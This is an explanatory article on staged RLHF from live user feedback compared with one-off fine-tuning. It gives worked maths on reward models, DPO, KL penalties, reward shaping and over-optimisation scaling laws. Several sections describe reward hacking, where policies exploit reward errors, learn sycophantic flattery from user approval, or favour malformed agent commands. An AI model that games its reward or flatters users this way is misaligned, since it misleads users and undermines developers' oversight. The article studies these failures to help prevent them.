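# Staged reinforcement learning from real user interactions, compared with one-off fine-tuning

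## One-off fine-tuning and the loop that replaces it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it on a vast amount of web text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but follows instructions unreliably, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. They usually do one-off, or static, fine-tuning, in which they train the model once on a fixed dataset, then release it and leave its weights unchanged until a successor replaces it.

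The alternative is to keep training after release. The developer turns what users do and say into a numerical reward, trains the model to increase that reward, checks the result, releases the new version and collects users' reactions to it. If the model learned something unwanted from the reward, the developer changes the reward before the next round. This is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights.

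### How training changes a model

Both approaches draw on the same few techniques, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers them all. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the accompanying course, uses a toy chatbot that must talk like a pirate. A user asks it how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the reply puts the figure at six. SFT on this example would adjust the weights to make each token of the reply more probable, given everything before it, by reducing the loss

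$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reply and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under a model with weights $\theta$. Trainers usually leave the prompt's own tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to answer and not to ask. Nothing in this loss can mark a reply as bad. If the dataset has six helicopters in it, six helicopters become more likely.

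Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would judge a response, so that training can express that one answer is better than another. Lambert's example is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer describes how air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones; the other is vague and ends with "it's basically just physics". A person picks the first. The reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, gives the two answers scores $r_c$ (chosen) and $r_r$ (rejected). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer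 scores 1.5 points higher, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update moves the weights according to the policy gradient, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reduces to this shape:

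$$\Delta\theta \propto A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make response $y$ more probable. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the response did than some baseline, such as the average for that prompt. Suppose the policy answers the sky question four times and scores 3, 1, 1 and 1. One common method subtracts the mean score of the other three responses from each response's score. The good answer gets an advantage of $3 - 1 = 2$ and becomes more likely, while each of the others gets $1 - 5/3 = -2/3$ and becomes less likely. Without the baseline, the update would push all four responses up because their scores are all positive, and only chance and the size of each push would separate them.

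Language-model training usually treats the whole response as one action with one reward. Lambert points out in *Training Overview* that the standard setup also has no later states, because the response does not determine the next prompt. In a real conversation, the user's next message depends on the response. A developer who wants the model to account for the third reply in an exchange has to build that into the reward.

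Left alone, the policy would chase the reward wherever it led, including to responses that score well and read badly, a failure known as over-optimisation. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the response probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model, typically the model as it stood before RL. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right),$$

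in which $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses and $\beta$ sets the price. This has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, a constant for each prompt, makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula holds because dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the KL distance between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus a constant. This distance reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical.

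Suppose the reference model gives a curt answer 80% of the time and a fuller one 20% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1 respectively. The best policy then gives the fuller answer 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 65% at $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. A response that the reference model would never give stays at zero whatever its reward. The formula doesn't account for errors in the reward, so a small $\beta$ moves the policy just as readily towards a response that was rewarded by mistake.

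Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula above for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ is then

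$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_c) - \log \rho(y_r)]\big).$$

In the example of the two sky answers, the policy starts out equal to the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the implied chance that a judge prefers the good answer is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the vague one, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the implied chance rises only to 0.53, so the loss keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. It pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes a drawback of this loss, which is that it rewards only the gap between the two answers. Both probabilities can therefore fall, provided the rejected answer's falls further, and the probability they lose may go to responses that appear nowhere in the data.

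### One round of the loop

For example, a user might ask an assistant to shorten a cover letter. The developer serves checkpoint 7, which writes a draft. The user replies that the draft sounds stiff, gets a second one, copies it and leaves.

The developer records the prompt, both drafts, the complaint, the copying, and which checkpoint wrote the drafts. A careful developer also stores the probability that checkpoint 7 gave to each token, because later corrections depend on it. The developer then assigns each draft a reward. A simple rule might give the first draft −1 for the complaint and the second +1 for the copying. Alternatively, the developer can train a reward model on thousands of such records to score drafts no user has seen. Training then produces checkpoint 8 by raising the probability of well-scored responses, using either policy gradient with a KL penalty or DPO on pairs like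 these two drafts.

The developer then tests checkpoint 8 on held-out prompts, runs safety checks, and compares it with checkpoint 7. The developer may also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to one version or the other. If checkpoint 8 passes, the developer releases it, and its drafts start the next round. If it has learned to write flattering letters, the developer changes the terms or weights of the reward before starting the next round. This is called reward shaping. One strict form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

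*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the same cycle in four steps: deploy and collect feedback, update the reward model, retrain by RL, then evaluate and repeat. It reports two rounds of this cycle on a single task, in which people asked an agent to build towers of various objects. The first round alone used 55,000 episodes. The participants were following a prompt from the researchers, so they were not users pursuing their own goals.

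The weights can change more or less often. At one extreme, the policy would update after every comparison. Since updating a large model is expensive, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) studies "iterative RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which uses large batches of feedback and few updates. Systems trained on user interactions also work in batches, though the batches can be short. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has shortened a round to about five hours.

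### Stages, paid rounds and user rounds

"Iterative" or "multi-stage" training can mean three different practices. A developer may run several kinds of training in sequence before a single release. It may repeat one kind of training many times, with paid raters judging each new checkpoint. Or it may release each checkpoint and train on the reactions of people who are using it for their own purposes. Only the third practice puts every intermediate version in front of the public, and only its judges have no instructions, pay or duty to be careful. Much of the evidence people cite for learning from users concerns paid raters.

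InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, set the pattern for training in stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for SFT and ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. RL against that reward model then used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Customers supplied most of the prompts while trying earlier versions in OpenAI's web interface, but contractors made all the judgments. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the reward-model and RL steps could be repeated continuously, though most of their comparisons came from models that had only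 been through SFT.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly every week. Crowdworkers talked with the new policies and chose between two responses at each turn. The researchers did this because the reward model was unreliable at high scores, since few responses in its training data were that good. A policy trained to score highly would supply the missing examples. Each week they mixed the new comparisons with the old, trained new reward models, and used those to train new policies. They called this process "online", although they retrained a new model in each round instead of continuing with the last one. Because RL narrows the variety of a model's responses, they also served several snapshots at once to keep the data diverse.

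Bai and colleagues also trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection, and the other used an even mixture of data from the original collection, an intermediate method and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the gain did not come from having more data. But each round also made responses harder to judge. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of the original comparisons but only 67% of those from the weekly models, whose responses were better and closer in quality.

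In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers took the same approach further, with more than 1.4 million comparisons from paid annotators, collected in weekly batches, and five successive versions (RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5). For the first four, they used rejection sampling, which means sampling several answers to a prompt, keeping the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tuning on it. For the fifth, they added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each step. V3, which was trained only on samples from V2, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, a small example of how repeated training can erode skills that aren't currently being rewarded. The researchers then brought back the best samples from all earlier versions and report, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem.

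### Multi-stage training in 2026

Pre-release pipelines have since grown beyond three steps. The open recipe Tülu 3, from 2024, ran SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and then RL on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check, such as math problems. This last step, called RL with verifiable rewards, needs no human judge. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, was trained by alternating SFT and RL. Its developers fine-tuned on selected reasoning samples, ran large-scale RL on checkable problems, used the resulting model to generate some 800,000 examples for another round of SFT, and finished with RL on a mixture of checkable problems and general preferences.

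According to Lambert's lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (December 2026), pre-training is now followed by a middle phase that uses the best web text and worked reasoning traces and overlaps with SFT. The next stage is RL across roughly a million environments, which are tasks where a model acts and receives a score. Many developers also train separate specialists for different domains and merge them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a student model produces its own responses and the specialists provide the training signal on them. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten each, according to Lambert's *Training Overview*.

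Computing has also shifted from pre-training towards RL. For DeepSeek R1, RL took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training. For Beam, an October 2026 model, it took more than 1.7 times as many, and for Inkling 2 Small, a month later, about four times as many by Lambert's estimate. GPU-hours somewhat overstate RL's share, since much of the time goes to generating samples. Lambert also reproduces figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, some of them estimates. They show pre-training falling from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%.

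In Lambert's diagram of modern post-training, a model goes through many rounds without users, in which a reward model or another language model scores its fresh responses. Only the final version is released to the public. So "one-off" fine-tuning is no longer necessarily simple, and it can include RL. The fair comparison for a loop with real users is a static model that has already been through these rounds.

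### Why the model's own responses matter

In all of these schemes, developers make an effort to collect judgments of responses from the model being trained. These responses are called on-policy data, while responses from another model or an older version are off-policy.

Part of the reason is that the policy gradient is an average over responses the current policy would produce. If the data come from an older checkpoint, each response has to be weighted by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under that checkpoint. A response whose probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.05 should count 2.5 times. Large ratios make training unstable, so PPO gives no additional credit once the ratio passes a limit, often 1.2. The problem is worse for long responses, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A 1% increase per token over 200 tokens gives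 a ratio of more than 7. Lambert's lecture lists the breakdown of exact corrections on long responses among the practical problems of current RL.

The reward model's scores also quickly lose accuracy as the policy improves and writes text unlike the reward model's training data. *Llama 2* gives this as the reason for collecting new preferences before each round. Another reason to collect new feedback is that feedback on a different model may concern errors the current one never makes.

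Experiments support the general point, with exceptions. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) identifies on-policy sampling as the key reason that methods that gather data during training outperform those that use a fixed dataset. It adds that a fixed-data method is in effect an online one if its dataset is regularly refreshed, which means that DPO can be used in a loop. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that whether on-policy data works better depends on the model. They trained three small models with DPO, using another model in place of human judges, and measured how often a standard benchmark preferred the results to reference answers. On-policy data raised Llama-3's score by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for existing data. For Zephyr, a weaker starting model, on-policy data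 added 5.6 points and existing data added 12.7. Phi-2, the smallest model, got slightly worse when trained on its own samples.

After a first round on existing data, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round with on-policy data, but only 3.0 from one with more existing data. Sun and colleagues infer that a model first needs varied examples, because its own output is too narrow, and benefits from its own samples once it is competent. Lambert reports a more sceptical line of work, Delta Learning, according to which the size of the quality gap within a pair matters more than where the responses came from. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 both paired answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a tiny one, so neither answer came from the model in training. These results do not show that fresh samples are always better, but they suggest that a loop works poorly at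 the start of training and better once the model is decent.

### What users provide

A deployed model has an advantage here because every reaction it receives concerns its own output, but the reactions vary greatly in quality. A user signal is anything users do or say that a developer treats as a judgment of a response. It is explicit if the user meant it as a rating, and implicit if the developer infers it from behaviour.

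| Signal | Type | Delay | How often it arises | What the user has seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Explicit | Seconds | When a user bothers to click | One response, perhaps half read |
| Choice between two responses | Explicit | Seconds | When the product offers a pair | Both responses side by side |
| Accepted edit | Implicit | Seconds | At nearly every suggestion | The proposed text or code, usually untried |
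| Kept edit | Implicit | Minutes to days | For every accepted edit | The edit in use |
| Follow-up message | Mostly implicit | Seconds to minutes | Whenever the conversation continues | The response, and sometimes the result of acting on it |
| Retention (the user comes back) | Implicit | Days to weeks | Once per user per period | Many responses, plus everything else about the product |

Feedback that arrives sooner is less informative. When a programmer accepts a suggestion at once, the developer learns only that it looked right, but a programmer who still has the code a day later has probably run it. Retention is closest to what a company wants to know, but it is the hardest signal to train on because credit for one return visit must be divided among dozens of responses. It also arrives late. In a loop with daily rounds, a signal that takes two weeks describes a checkpoint fourteen versions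 old, so the data are off-policy before training begins.

Even explicit signals are noisy. In *Preference Data*, Lambert shows two answers with almost the same content that ChatGPT asked him to choose between. He notes that some products train on such choices and others use them only to compare models. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures per request and train on the one the user selects.

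User feedback is limited by what users can judge, and collecting more of it doesn't remove that limit. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't tell a confident false response from a confident true one, and may give either a thumbs up. Lambert relays a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the response. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. A company that employs paid raters can give these roles to different people, but real users always judge the responses to their own prompts.

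## How the reward is reshaped between rounds

Some changes to a reward help a model learn the same goal faster, and others replace the goal. In 1999, researchers devised a test to distinguish between them in RL tasks with many steps. By that test, nearly every change developers make to a chatbot's reward replaces the goal.

### Hints that leave the goal alone

In a classical RL task, a system repeatedly takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. If the only reward comes at the end, the system may wander for a long time before it finds any, so designers add smaller rewards as hints. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) shows how a hint can backfire. In its example, a bicycle loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back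 loses 1, so each trip back and forth gains a point, and the bicycle can earn more by repeating it forever than by reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for approaching the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The remedy is to charge as much for riding away as riding closer pays. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in general form. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which estimates how promising the state is, and adds to the reward for each step

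$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are best under the new reward and the old one. They also proved that no other added term guarantees this when the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves.

The reason is that the added terms cancel along the way. Over three steps, they sum to

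$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Suppose a coding agent takes three steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the potential is the number of tests its program passes. The program passes 2 tests at the start, 5 after the first step and 8 after the second, and the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The added terms are 2.5, 2.2 and −8, and their discounted sum is $2.5 + 1.98 - 6.48 = -2$. A less capable agent that goes from 2 tests to 1 and then to 3 receives −1.1, 1.7 and −3. The first agent gets positive reward earlier, but the discounted sum is −2 for both.

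The potential must be zero at the final state, because otherwise the sum would include a bonus that depended on where the agent stopped. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential for finite episodes. The potential doesn't have to be accurate, and it may change during training, provided each step subtracts exactly what the step before it added. *Length Value Model* (2026) instead recommends a fixed potential, because the standard proof doesn't directly cover one that the developer updates alongside the policy.

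Adding potential-based rewards speeds up learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials added to its estimates of future reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that ordinary bonuses can also change which course of action is preferable, even when given only once for reaching a milestone, and that a bonus given at every step can favour dragging a task out.

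### When the whole response is one action

Most preference training of language models has one step, from the prompt $x$ to a final state with potential zero. The shaping term is therefore $\gamma \cdot 0 - \Phi(x) = -\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every response to that prompt.

A reward term that depends only on the prompt does not change the learned policy. Subtracting the average score for the prompt removes the term from the advantage. It also cancels in the Bradley-Terry and DPO losses, and the normalising constant $Z(x)$ absorbs it in the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. That solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so two rewards lead to the same policy only if they differ by a constant for each prompt. Any change that alters which of two responses scores higher therefore changes the goal. Developers still call such changes reward shaping, but the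 1999 guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy does not cover them.

Potential-based shaping is still useful when a model takes many steps. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) sets out the conditions for using it with agents, where the potential can depend on the whole history so far. *Length Value Model* treats each token as a step and bases the potential on a prediction of the remaining length, which spreads information about the outcome over the tokens without rewarding short answers for being short. In a loop with real users, this kind of shaping could help an agent learn which of, say, forty steps led to a thumbs up, but it could not correct a thumbs up that the user gave for flattery.

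### What developers change in practice

When a reward reinforces the wrong behaviour, developers deliberately change the training goal. They can add a signal, reweight existing signals, relabel cases they used to discard, or add a constraint.

A new signal can cover something the old reward missed. Lambert suggests that developers could tune models on implicit feedback, such as users asking for another answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. He also warns that more specific rewards make training more likely to become unstable, because RL is good at finding whatever a detailed reward scores too highly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) similarly observes that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

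A small change to the reward's weights can reverse which response is preferred. Suppose response A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for user approval, while response B scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the reward is helpfulness plus $w$ times approval, A gets $0.8 + 0.2w$ and B gets $0.7 + 0.9w$. B's reward is higher when $0.7w > 0.1$, or when $w$ exceeds about 0.14. Approval can decide the outcome with about a seventh of the weight of helpfulness because the two responses differ much more in approval. Meta had to choose such a weight when it trained on users' heart reactions. A developer can tell little from the weights without knowing how much each score varies among the responses the model produces.

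Relabelling assigns rewards to attempts that would otherwise be missing from the data. Suppose an agent attempts hard tasks that it completes 30% of the time, earning +1 for success and −1 for failure, or −0.4 on average. The developer discards any attempt that ends in a malformed command, since no user judged the result. A discarded attempt causes no update, which with a baseline of zero is equivalent to a reward of zero, higher than the average of −0.4. Training would then favour malformed commands over valid attempts that usually fail. Scoring malformed commands as −1 removes this incentive, and Cursor made this kind of fix to its coding agent, Composer.

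*IR³* (2026) compares several ways to repair a reward after separating it into a part that reflects quality and a part that the model has learned to exploit. The developer can drop the exploited part or subtract it as a penalty. A penalty also lowers the reward for good responses that share the exploited feature, such as an answer that is long because the question was hard. The developer can instead set a ceiling on how often the feature appears. If at most 5% of answers may be flattering and the current rate is 12%, training raises the penalty on flattery; if the rate falls to 3%, training lowers the penalty. The developer then doesn't have to guess the right weight for the penalty, but this method controls only the features the developer has thought to measure.

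Developers can also keep the order of the scores and change their spacing. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared common methods in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* and found that a shaped reward should have an upper limit, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method subtracts a reference score from the reward model's score and passes the difference through the sigmoid function $\sigma$. Raising the difference from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. The policy therefore gains little from extreme scores, which are also the ones a reward model is most likely to get wrong. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, their method beat the other shaping methods they tried.

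### Why rounds compound

Over several rounds, the effect of the KL penalty depends on which model serves as the reference. If the developer uses the latest checkpoint each time and leaves the reward unchanged, the exact solution for the first two rounds is

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta} = \pi_0\,e^{r/(\beta/k)}.$$

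*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that, for a training method that uses each round's policy as the reference for the next, $k$ rounds produce the same policy as a single round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. Five rounds are therefore equivalent to one round with a KL penalty one-fifth as strong.

If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, then with $\beta = 1$ each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better-scored response by $e \approx 2.72$.

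| Round | Probability of the better-scored response | KL from the previous checkpoint | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.005 | 0.65 |

A developer who monitored only the distance from the previous checkpoint would see the smallest change in the fifth round, although by then the policy has almost stopped producing one of its two answers. The probability of a rare response can rise just as steeply. If it starts at 1%, and the response has the same reward gap over everything else, it reaches 2.7% after one round and 60% after five.

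By the same arithmetic, the choice of weights matters more with each round. If A and B from the earlier example start equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, then after one round the model gives B 43% of the time with $w = 0.1$ and 60% with $w = 0.2$. An A/B test might barely detect the difference. After five rounds, the figures are 18% and 88%.

Developers can't detect a problem from the measured reward either. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection* shows that, along this path, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward among the policy's responses. A variance can't be negative, so the score developers are training on never falls, whether or not the answers are getting better.

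Keeping the original model as the reference stops the compounding, because every round then has the same solution. But some developers move the reference deliberately. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs the KL term came to dominate the loss and updates shrank, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot.

Real training also departs from the exact solution, sometimes for the better. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the same equivalence between $k$ resets of the reference and a penalty of $\beta/k$. But when they trained summarisation models, resets led to a higher true reward than lowering $\beta$. Their explanation is that reward hacking tends to exploit regions where a slight change to the text greatly alters its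 score, while training with resets tends to settle where the score is less sensitive. They note that the reward may still be wrong in those regions. If most users like flattery, the error would be broad and consistent, and resets would offer no obvious protection.

### How far a reward can be trusted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of over-optimisation with models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on the small models and scored the results with the gold one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, the gold score under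 RL followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score rises, peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the peak comes at a KL of about 20, and all the gain has gone by a KL of about 148. The small model's own score keeps climbing after the peak.

Larger reward models and more data postponed the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less, and their scores peaked at about the same distance. Like early stopping, the KL penalty kept the policy at a shorter distance but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the KL result might depend on their training settings.

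Later work extended the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, so doing without a reward model does not avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the role of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to pin down. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

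$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL distance the developer allows. Distance beyond about $\log M$ gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, again in place of people, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Adding users does little to make a reward safe to optimize harder, because the justified KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.9 to 11.5 and the achievable gain by only 29%. If every round adds an equal batch of data, ten rounds justify a KL only 2.3 higher than one round does. The theory assumes that the compared pairs were chosen without knowledge of which responses were good. A loop compares responses from an already improved policy, so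 its data may be more useful than the formula implies.

### When a fresh reward model helps

Gao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the developer trained a new reward model on fresh feedback in each round. Splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k,$$

an improvement of $b\,d\log k$. With the illustrative values above, five rounds covering the distance at which a single round has lost everything would gain 7.8 instead of zero. This was a prediction, and it assumed that distances add up and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round.

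Experimental results have been less favourable. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated judge. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. It stayed positive when the reward model was refreshed and the policy restarted from the SFT model each round. The best method trained the reward model on comparisons pooled from all rounds. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained.

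Policies that continued from the previous checkpoint did worse. In one setup, the policy over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward model kept improving. Averaging the old and new weights improved the average result but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the SFT model also stops the compounding, since each round measures its KL penalty from the same starting point. Anthropic's researchers restarted this way in their weekly rounds in 2022. But restarting means the policy must relearn everything each round, which becomes impractical when rounds last hours.

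The compounding formula helps explain what refreshing can fix. If the reward changes from round to round and the reference moves with the policy, the rewards add up in the exponent:

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\,e^{(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k)/\beta}.$$

Suppose each reward is the true value plus an error. The true part grows in proportion to $k$. Errors that are independent between rounds partly cancel and grow only as $\sqrt{k}$, so the policy increasingly follows the true part. Errors that recur in every round grow as fast as the true part. A fresh reward model therefore helps against mistakes about unfamiliar text, which new labels can correct, but not against a bias in the people who supply the labels. The simulations can't show the effect of such a bias because their gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledged leaving out cases where labellers choose an answer that only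 appears to be what they want.

Users' preferences may also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of a system that retrains on the outputs users select, while its outputs change what users prefer. With fixed preferences, the main risk is that retraining amplifies an existing bias. When preferences also change, they can drift and the outputs can lose their variety. Fresh feedback would not reveal the drift, since users would be reporting their new preferences accurately. Mixing outside reference data into each round helps stabilise the process.

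### Users who give no feedback

Most users never rate or copy a response. A developer who counts each uncopied response as a failure will underrate the kinds that people seldom copy, and this error recurs in every round.

Suppose 60% of users like a factual answer and half of those copy it, while 80% like a conversational reply but only 5% of those copy it. The copy rates are then 30% and 4%. A reward model trained on copying would score the factual answer much higher, even though more users liked the conversational reply. Over several rounds, the policy's conversational replies would become more like text that users can paste.

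Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a correction called ImplicitRM. It assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and are also in the habit of acting on such a response. That creates four groups: users who like the response and would act, like it and would not, dislike it and would act, and dislike it and would not. Only the first group leaves a trace. ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a frozen language model, one to estimate $p$, the chance that the user likes the response, and the other to estimate $q$, the chance that they would act. From these it calculates how likely it is that a user who did not copy a response liked it anyway:

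$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{1 - pq}.$$

In the example, this is 43% for the factual answer and 79% for the conversational reply. ImplicitRM counts each uncopied response as partly liked and partly disliked in those proportions, then retrains both networks and recalculates. If the estimates are right, the liked share returns to 60% for the factual answer ($0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.43$) and 80% for the conversational reply.

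Wang and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on three datasets of rated responses. They turned the ratings into likes and dislikes, then hid some of the likes according to an assumed chance that a user would act. They then measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
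| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, a change that several older methods also make. This correction matters most when feedback is scarce. On UltraFeedback, the gap between ImplicitRM and the simple approach was about 65 percentage points when one in ten satisfied users acted, and 10 points when nine in ten did. When Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a safety test, with ImplicitRM and 0.84 with the simple approach.

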